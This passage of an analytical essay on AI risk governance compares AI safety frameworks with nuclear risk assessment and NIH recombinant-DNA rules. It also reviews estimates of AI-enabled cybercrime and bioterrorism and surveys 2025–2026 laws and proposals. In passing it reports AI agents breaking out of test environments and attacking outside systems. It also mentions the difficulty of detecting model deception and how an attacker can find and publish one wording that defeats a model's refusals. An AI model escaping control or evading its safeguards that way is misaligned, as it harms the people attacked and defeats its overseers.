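The European code calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods to estimate and model systemic risks, but it doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is still no consensus on the best methods. The evidence was thinner in December 2024, when Karnofsky argued that nobody could yet assess the risks rigorously and that a mature understanding might take decades. That month, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative.

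Karnofsky was therefore right about the state of the field. But that may not excuse vague commitments, because people can write strict rules for a danger they can't measure. Nuclear regulators wrote such rules for nearly twenty years, and biologists took less than two years to write theirs.

### The first estimates of a meltdown

In 1957, a US government report put the chance of a major reactor accident at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor-year. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the estimate was little use for making decisions. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a frustrating, decades-long search for better probabilities. Meanwhile, regulators relied on what the society calls a "conservative, qualitative philosophy". They based detailed rules on experience, test results and expert judgement, and required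 safety margins and several layers of protection. Inspectors could tell whether a plant complied with the rules, even though nobody had calculated how much risk remained.

The first large-scale calculation came in 1975, when a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, finished the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400, for the NRC. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the NRC, Bartel (2016) credits the study with introducing risk assessment to reactor regulation.

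Rasmussen's team had almost no accidents to count, so they broke an accident down into smaller events that engineers knew more about. They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and works back to the valves, pumps and human errors that could have caused the failure. To get the frequency of each route to a meltdown, they multiplied together the figures for the events along it, as in the example of the cooling plant.

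The team estimated the chance of a complete meltdown by any route at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one complete meltdown every 200 years on average. The team concluded that the risk to any individual was far smaller than the risk of dying in a car crash.

Critics attacked the study at once. A panel of the American Physical Society objected that the team had counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out cancers that might appear years later. After congressional hearings in 1976, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said that his group approved of the method and had no reason to think the risk estimate too high or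 too low, and was sure only that the team had claimed too much precision. For example, if the true rate could be ten times higher or lower, the fleet might have a meltdown every 20 years or every 2,000.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Engineers continued to argue about the figures. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study's results but calculated that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. In 1982, the same firm concluded that the study's probabilities had been too low, and an industry institute replied that the firm's new figures were 30 times too high.

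Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant lost its cooling water through a small leak, and its operators made matters worse. Rasmussen's team had written that small leaks were more likely than large ones to cause a loss of coolant, and that analysts had to allow for human error. One accident couldn't show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was correct, but it showed that the team had identified important risks, and the study regained its reputation.

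The method still spread slowly. The NRC circulated draft guidance on using it in February 1984. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a mid-1980s report by Congress's auditors, called it "an emerging aid" to regulation. The NRC adopted its numerical safety goal in 1986, and every US nuclear plant submitted its own risk assessment in the 1990s.

Karnofsky's estimate of decades therefore looks reasonable, since a numerical goal came 29 years after the 1957 report. But regulators managed risk throughout those years. They had strict rules before they had any usable estimate, and a rough estimate more than ten years before they had a goal to compare it with. The study was also useful before anyone trusted its estimate of the total risk, because it ranked the dangers.

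Its ranking had gaps too. The team recognised that a tsunami could strike a coastal plant, but judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. The study covered American plants, but in 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the Fukushima plant in Japan. An assumption like that can go unnoticed in a numerical estimate as easily as in a verbal one such as "unlikely".

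### Rules for a hypothetical danger

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. This had never happened, and nobody could say how likely it was.

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California. They drew up voluntary guidelines that matched the precautions for an experiment to its estimated danger, and advised against doing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued more detailed guidelines, which laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. The NIH defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and for some experiments it also required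 weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. It began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated and the feared harms did not appear.

These guidelines were effectively if-then commitments. If an experiment belonged to a given class, the laboratory had to have the containment for that class. The biologists chose the classes by judgement, without calculating any probabilities, so Campos could have asked them the same questions about acceptable risk that he asked Anthropic. Karnofsky can fairly cite the case as an example of starting with rough rules and revising them.

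But the NIH guidelines were rough in a different way from the early AI frameworks. The NIH was unsure how much protection each experiment needed, but its guidelines specified the protection, and a visitor to a laboratory could see whether it was there. The NIH also started with strict requirements and loosened them after learning more. A company that starts with loose requirements may not learn that it needs to tighten them until there is an accident.

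Asilomar does not prove that such rules would control a serious danger, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. The NIH also funded much of the research and could withdraw the money. Nobody had that power over AI companies in 2023.

### Why the nuclear method is hard to copy

Rasmussen's method works best when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can't do this for the most advanced AI, which people use for all kinds of purposes in places the developer doesn't control. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that AI systems adapt to new settings and reach their outputs in ways that are hard to see, and that an assessment has to cover their effects on society as well as technical failures.

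A nuclear reactor has a fixed design and may run for decades, so engineers can spend years studying it. AI developers replace their models every few months, and customers connect them to new tools, so a risk estimate for one version may not hold for the next.

Engineers can also test a reactor's parts, such as its pumps, separately, but a language model has no comparable part that handles refusals. Its developer can count how often the whole model refuses dangerous requests, but the result depends on which requests the testers tried.

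The biggest difference from estimating how often a pump will fail is that some users try to make an AI model's protections fail. Suppose a model refuses 999 of 1,000 differently worded requests for weapons advice. If users chose their wording at random, the advice would get out once in every 1,000 requests. But an attacker can search for the one wording that works, use it every time and publish it, which raises the failure rate to close to 100 percent for people who have read about it.

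Nuclear analysts also have to guess. Their figures come from past operation, component tests and expert judgement, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the NRC surveys experts too. But the guesses in a reactor assessment fill gaps between many measured quantities, whereas most of the quantities in an AI assessment are guesses.

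These differences make it very hard to estimate the total risk from an AI model. They matter less for a single danger, such as a novice using a model to build a biological weapon, because analysts can write out the steps that would lead to harm, and several groups had tried to do this by 2025.

### Estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the company frameworks, has published some of the most detailed attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Campos is a co-author.

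For each kind of attack, they multiply four quantities to get the expected damage per year:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage that a successful attack causes.

Modest effects can combine into a large one under this formula. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50 percent, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

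Murray and colleagues first estimated the four quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on case studies, reports on criminal groups and expert reviews. The data is poor because attackers publish very little about their failures, and victims report only the attacks they notice and are willing to admit.

They then asked experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those bounds. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. A computer drew thousands of random values from the resulting ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

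This took so much work that the team did it for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two they reduced it, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare simulated experts with human ones, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times as high. The human experts also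 made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because that expert had overlooked the starting value.

The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The calculation also leaves out the developer's safeguards, improvements in defence and entirely new kinds of attack.

Even so, the exercise shows where the uncertainty lies. The human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed differed by less than 6 percent on average. They disagreed much more about how many people would attack, how often, and how much damage they would do. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the other quantities have no upper limit. But if the pattern holds, companies and governments would need better data on criminals and victims, as well as better capability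 tests, to make the estimates reliable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a similar calculation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and compares the result with a legal benchmark of $1 billion in damage. One input is a success rate, which was 3 in 10 in an earlier evaluation and 6 in 10 in a more recent one. Using the newer figure would double the estimated damage from any attack that depends on this rate. The calculation also assumes that the number of extra attacks is proportional to the present number, although AI might let a few people launch far more attacks than they could on their own.

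### Estimates of biological attacks

Data is even scarcer for biological weapons. Few people have tried to use them, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the lack of reliable estimates makes it hard to set a risk threshold for such rare events. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, according to experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), so a written test can't easily measure it.

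In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that one person or a very small group would engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. He estimated how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would try and how often the authorities would stop them. He then estimated the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He based his figures on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

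Righetti compared a world without such AI help with one in which AI passes two thresholds, enabling an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helping attackers plan. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, with and without several hypothetical AI capabilities.

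| Source | Yearly chance without the AI capabilities | Yearly chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (range 0.01–1%) | 0.6% (range 0.1–3.3%) |
| Survey of 46 experts, median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The ranges cover 90 percent of the probability. The survey asked about a somewhat different event, so its risk levels are not directly comparable with the others. In all three rows, the capabilities multiply the risk by five to seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's report before they answered, and he had used forecasting data.

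Righetti's range is also very wide. The top of his estimate with AI is almost 90 times the bottom. Much of the uncertainty concerns people's intentions, and laboratory experiments can't check his assumptions about them. He assumes that about 3 in 100 million science and engineering graduates would try to make a virus in a given year without AI, and 6 in 100 million with it.

The estimate is useful even though its ranges are wide. Righetti calculated that the AI capabilities would cause about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. He concluded that a developer whose model passed these thresholds would probably need some targeted protections. If his figure were ten times too high, the expected loss would still be $10 billion a year, enough to justify a safeguard that cost $1 billion and prevented most of it.

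He also made the estimate before anyone had shown that an AI model could do these things. Karnofsky had suggested that developers might not get well-grounded answers until dangerous systems existed. That is probably true of precise answers, but rough ones were possible earlier. Campos had proposed a panel of forecasters and experts to provide them in October 2023, and surveying experts was already an established method.

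### Karnofsky's grey zone

If a company with a tolerance of 1 percent a year accepted Righetti's estimate, neither the company nor a critic could show whether its risk was below or above that limit, because the estimate ranges from 0.15 to 13 percent. Karnofsky described this grey zone in February 2026 and expected companies to remain in it for a long time.

A trial by Hong and colleagues shows how hard it is to assess these risks rigorously. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that stood in for making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the other group.

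The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. AI might have doubled the success rate, and the trial could easily have missed it. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

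The result does count against the largest effects, because an increase of 10 percentage points, the amount in Righetti's scenario, lies outside the interval. But Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. If each trial takes most of a year, companies will always rely on evidence about older models. The results of different trials are also hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing studies of how much AI helps, because some use written tests and others use laboratory work.

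Such research can still reduce disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a mid-2025 trial by the research group Active Site, which appears to be the same trial. After the superforecasters and experts saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, and most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Laboratory success is only one of the things an attacker needs, and they predicted that the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

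When a trial is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Campos would require the developer to show that the risk is low, so the model would not be released. If a government instead had to show that the risk is high before it could intervene, the company could release the model. Better science would make inconclusive results less common, but someone would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

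Anthropic accepted the burden of proof in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 protections on inconclusive evidence. It could do this because the protections existed and it could keep selling the model. But Karnofsky thought that crossing the company's next thresholds would have required a pause or a slowdown, and he described an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models did not have the relevant capabilities. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but it is a reason to have someone other than the company judge inconclusive evidence.

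Karnofsky did not reject Campos's burden of proof in principle. He wrote that if governments asked him what regulation would make the risks low, he would suggest an FDA-inspired system in which developers have to make the case that their risks are low. He objected to one company accepting that burden while its competitors did not.

### Features that need no new science

Critics have complained about many missing features at once, and a lack of science explains only some of them.

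| Missing feature | What a company would need to provide it |
|---|---|
| Reliable estimate of total risk | New methods, and data that may not exist yet |
| Strong evidence that a very capable model won't cause harm of its own accord | New methods of detecting deception |
| Rough estimate for one kind of harm | A few months, money and a panel of experts |
| Stated risk tolerance | A decision about how much risk to impose on others |
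| Executive responsible for risk | An appointment, with the authority to object |
| Internal audit | Staff who do not report to the people they check |
| Log of changes, with reasons | Someone to write it |

Only the first two clearly need new science. A company could have appointed a risk officer in 2023 without knowing whether its yearly risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and publishes a log of changes to its policy, so an AI company can do both. The SaferAI audit fits this division, since a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75 percent for governance, far more than for analysing risk.

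An auditor can check many commitments even if nobody can measure the risk. A defender might answer that governance achieves little without such measurements, and an auditor indeed can't say whether a company has kept the theft of its model "highly unlikely" if nobody knows what that means. But Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and an auditor could have checked the dates of the tests against the training records. An auditor could also check whether the company ran the tests as described, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether managers overruled the safety staff.

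The history of WASH-1400 gives another reason to put governance first. The study's worst fault was false confidence, and outside reviewers corrected it before an accident had tested the study. They could do this without a better estimate of the risk because they had access to the work and enough independence to criticise it. An AI company could give its reviewers the same access and independence.

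External review has practical difficulties. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic wanted reviewers with no connections that might bias them. Such reviewers were hard to find, because many Anthropic employees share social circles with people who work on AI safety, and might donate to the non-profits that would do the reviewing. He also worried that a reviewer might criticise the company unfairly based on confidential details that the company could not discuss in public. These problems may take years to solve, which is a reason to start early.

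Karnofsky's premise therefore holds for only some of the missing features. No company could have given a reliable figure for its total risk in 2023, and none can today. But that doesn't explain why, in October 2025, most of the twelve companies in the audit still had no internal audit of their risk management and no executive responsible for it.

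## Were there realistic alternatives to waiting?

Karnofsky's defence depends on a political claim as well as a scientific one. Even if no company could have written a rigorous commitment in 2023, that excuses the rough ones only if the likely alternative was to delay risk management. Some people had instead proposed halting development, limiting the computing power used in training, or passing simple binding rules and improving them later. Others preferred to leave AI unregulated until the science matured, which is the waiting Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

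### Halting and waiting

Campos wanted companies to stop until they could show that the risk was acceptably low. The best argument for this is that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Wildeford uses the Austin Dam as an example of a disaster that people did learn from. Its collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law.

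A version of this option has since reached Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes a bill that would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027.

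The suspension would be only as strict as the requirements for lifting it. A regulator who wanted weak rules could lift it in weeks, while one who demanded the proof Campos asked for might never lift it. Someone would therefore still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, though the halt would protect people in the meantime.

Wildeford also sets out the case for waiting, although he doesn't recommend it. He wrote in February 2025 that the technologies for guarding against AI risks were "in their infancy", and that it is hard to write good rules for harms that nobody has studied well. Bad rules can also last. Under an American environmental law, reviews of large projects sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

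Some existing laws would still apply to companies in the meantime. After a political consultant used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to discourage voters, regulators fined him $6 million under a 1991 law. Courts can also hold a careless company liable for harm. But fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for all the damage a pandemic would cause.

Few people defended waiting as a general policy. It was more common to object that a particular bill was premature. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" but also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

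### Limits on computing power

A limit on training compute avoids most of the problems of capability tests, because regulators can measure computation without knowing what a model can do. Christiano, who defended the voluntary policies, suggested in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of the leading models grows. This would give society more time to adapt and lead to fewer surprises. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that a US moratorium on training runs larger than any so far would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a convincing way to bound the risks.

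The weakness of such a limit is that developers also find better training methods. Suppose that companies' computing power grows fourfold a year and that better methods double the value of each unit of it every year. Effective compute then grows eightfold a year and reaches 64 times its starting level in two years. If a law let computing power only double each year, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year and reach the same level in three years, a delay of one year. If methods didn't improve, the law would delay reaching that level by three years, from three years to six.

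### Simple rules first

Nuclear regulators and the NIH started with simple binding rules and refined them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now recommends much the same for AI, which amounts to applying Karnofsky's start-up method to law. It calls for "consensus safeguards today" that governments strengthen as they learn.

He objected that every change to a law means a new political fight. Legislators can partly avoid this by writing a general duty into the law and leaving the details to a regulator, as they did for aircraft. The regulator can then change the details without a vote.

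In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a general duty on AI developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden a developer to release a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required yearly outside audits. "Unreasonable" is as vague as anything in the companies' frameworks, but a court would have decided what it meant.

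### What "realistic" means

An alternative to waiting can be unrealistic because people are unable to carry it out or because they are unwilling to. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky quotes RAND's judgement that its highest level of security, which would be needed against the best-resourced states, is "currently not possible". His objection to a halt is about willingness. Companies know how to stop training a model, but he doubts that they will, or that governments will make them.

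His own account of 2023 weakens that doubt as a defence of the first commitments. He recalls that companies introduced them when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. Prominent scientists had recently warned of catastrophe, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. He writes that anyone who extrapolated from that year would have expected a very different 2026. The alternatives therefore looked more realistic when the companies were choosing than they did in hindsight.

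In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger praised the commitments as proposals that could "realistically be adopted". But most of the safety in his plan came from a later and much more difficult step, in which governments would make the hardest tests binding.

Companies influence what governments are willing to do. Karnofsky has observed that it is much easier for regulation to require practices that developers already follow. If so, a company that declines to take a precaution also makes a law requiring it less likely. Companies also lobby, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, MalcolmMcLeod, argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should stop treating political will as something outside his control and tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

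Seven months later, Amodei called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports on his second essay, in which he asks for laws on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and for "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His appeal shows that a company's view of what is realistic can change quickly, and that a company can choose to argue for more. An earlier appeal might not have worked, since this one came after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, which alarmed lawmakers and companies.

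Companies can also achieve only so much by arguing. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Competition is the other obstacle. Wildeford describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. In that case, companies might keep a voluntary agreement as long as each could check on the others. Karnofsky thinks this description is too optimistic, because some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, at least one company would refuse such an agreement, and only a law could restrain it. His reason for rejecting a pause by one company is therefore also a reason to want binding rules for all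 of them.

### Whether the commitments drew effort away from direct limits

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that defenders of the commitments can't simply cite the lack of other options if the commitments themselves made those options less likely. He has also reported that Anthropic employees repeatedly told him the company's policy was binding.

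Habryka described a choice people worried about AI had faced about three years earlier. Some, including him, wanted to persuade policymakers that progress was already too fast and should slow down, mainly through limits on training compute. Others wanted governments and companies to promise to act once a model became dangerous. He argued that most of the available effort went into the second plan, through model-testing groups such as METR and work inside companies and governments. He called this a huge waste of resources and said, "If-then commitments are dead." In his view, lawmakers had shown more interest in direct regulation than in conditional regulation.

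Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He agreed that political will had fallen well short of his hopes and that some of the original hopes for the policies now looked untenable. But he thought the evidence counted even more heavily against movements for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, only for making companies report large ones. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point when Anthropic's original policy implied one, because the earlier pause would have given researchers fewer chances to learn about safety while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

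The disagreement was partly about what counted as direct regulation. Habryka said he meant measures such as legal liability for harm, which would act as a tax on AI development, and moratoriums on new data centres, which Sanders and other members of Congress had proposed. He did not mean a sudden pause. He also counted SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act as direct regulation, though SB 1047 is a less clear example because it would have required developers to write safety plans as well as face liability.

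They also disagreed about how much effort the commitments had absorbed. Habryka estimated that about 60 percent of talent and funding had moved to such plans. Karnofsky replied that testing models for dangerous capabilities was an older idea with other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither the tests nor the commitments. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical work on AI safety. Another commenter listed more than a dozen employees with earlier ties to the field, and Barnes softened her claim.

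Habryka also weakened his earlier claim that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around its policy, later guessing that the policy was responsible for 15 to 20 percent of the company's work. Another participant told him that his view of the policies had "aged better" than their own, but did not accept all of his conclusions. A third, who had campaigned for a conditional treaty, saw no interest in either approach.

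Nobody in the exchange had counted the people or the money, so the figures are impressions. Karnofsky saw little appetite for direct limits, but that may be partly because few people were asking lawmakers for them. Habryka can't show that more advocacy would have succeeded. He is right that plans for binding rules got further than the word "unrealistic" suggests, since SB 1047 failed only when the governor vetoed it. But he was wrong that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and European regulation already used the same structure.

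### What the laws require

Laws in several places now require AI companies to have safety frameworks. Some let officials object to a weak framework, while others let them object only when a company ignores its own.

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice describes one way to comply. For weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a company that signs the code must:

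- define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on the model's capabilities
- justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable
- add a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the protections
- go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

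This is much of the procedure Campos asked for, but the company still chooses its own risk tolerance and does not have to state it as a probability. However, the AI Office can challenge the company's reasons, and fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act still applies to Meta, which declined to sign the code.

The code borrowed heavily from the voluntary frameworks. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that a company following the code uses the method of a responsible scaling policy to decide whether risks are acceptable. But the legal duty did not depend on those frameworks. European lawmakers reached political agreement on the Act in early December 2023, when Anthropic was the only one of the three pioneers that had published a framework. Europe did not have to choose between voluntary commitments and waiting, because it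 imposed a broad duty first and then used the companies' work to fill in the details.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, protections, security and use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or making false statements about it, but the company can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

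The fines are also small. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest of them. For a developer of that size, the European maximum would be about 15 times as high.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's, although it sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

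Legislators in two large states voted for a binding standard that did not depend on what a company had promised, but in both states the governor kept it out of the law. The laws the two states did enact require companies to publish the kind of document that leading companies were already publishing. This supports Karnofsky's view that voluntary practice can become law, but the laws mostly adopted the form of that practice without adding the rigour that critics had found missing.

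Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Regular audits could catch a company that ignores its framework between incidents. But an auditor can't fail a company for promising too little unless someone other than the company has set a standard to judge it by.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to implement those controls, hire an external auditor to check both, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

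These are mostly the governance features that the SaferAI audit had found missing a year earlier. The companies had since become more willing to adopt them, after a summer of incidents and with the government asking for them.

The accord does not define "robust" or set a risk tolerance. Each company chooses its own auditor, and new developers are not bound unless they sign. The Cato Institute welcomes this flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. It also points out that nobody knows what penalties a company would face, or whether a good audit would protect it from legal action. Like SB 53, the accord would at most hold companies to their own commitments.

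### Who should set the standard

Many groups wanted more than that. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026), an advocacy group whose full name is Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined others including Consumer Reports in asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. By late November there were several detailed plans:

- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal for the US government
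- a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes
- recommendations to California's governor, covered in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)
- a plan by the Australian government, covered in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

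| Plan | Who sets the safeguards | Who checks them | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Each company, in a published safety plan | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks |
| California recommendations | The state sets a baseline | Independent testers | The state, in an emergency |
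| Australian plan | Companies publish frameworks under legislated standards | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | Not specified |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the approach closest to risk management in mature industries. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modeled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Examiners with full access to models and facilities would then check the safeguards while a company was still building a model, much as bank examiners work inside large banks.

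The important change from Anthropic's own safety levels is that the company would no longer decide its model's level or what that level required. Six months is too short to estimate AI risk reliably, but it may be long enough to write rough rules based on judgement, which is how the NIH began. The proposal does not state how much risk would be acceptable. Its liability plan is narrower than the rest, covering only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

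Sorting models into hazard levels still requires tests. In Business Standard, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, made this objection to Amodei's proposals. He pointed out that Amodei wants to block models above certain capability thresholds but concedes that the measures for doing so are still in development. Desai argued that nobody can enforce the thresholds until those measures exist. In the meantime, a regulator could use a cruder trigger, such as training compute, and accept that it would catch some harmless models.

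Anthropic's draft bill handles uncertainty in the opposite way. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term danger of a disaster that would cost more than $1 billion or kill or gravely injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. As described, the bill specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. The government would also have to persuade a judge, and it would probably fail if its evidence were as inconclusive as Anthropic's own on biological weapons.

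Britain has not settled the question of acceptable risk either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its AI Security Institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements and hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to move faster. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in regulation, starting with the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks", which Campos had asked Anthropic to do three years earlier. The list also includes a "power to stop".

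The US Congress had not passed binding safety standards for the most advanced models by early December 2026. AP expects Democrats to have a new opportunity to pass them, perhaps with some Republican help, when they take control of Congress in 2027. But it describes an "uphill battle" against the slow pace of legislation and Trump's opposition to anything that might hinder the industry.

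## Did imprecise commitments change what companies did?

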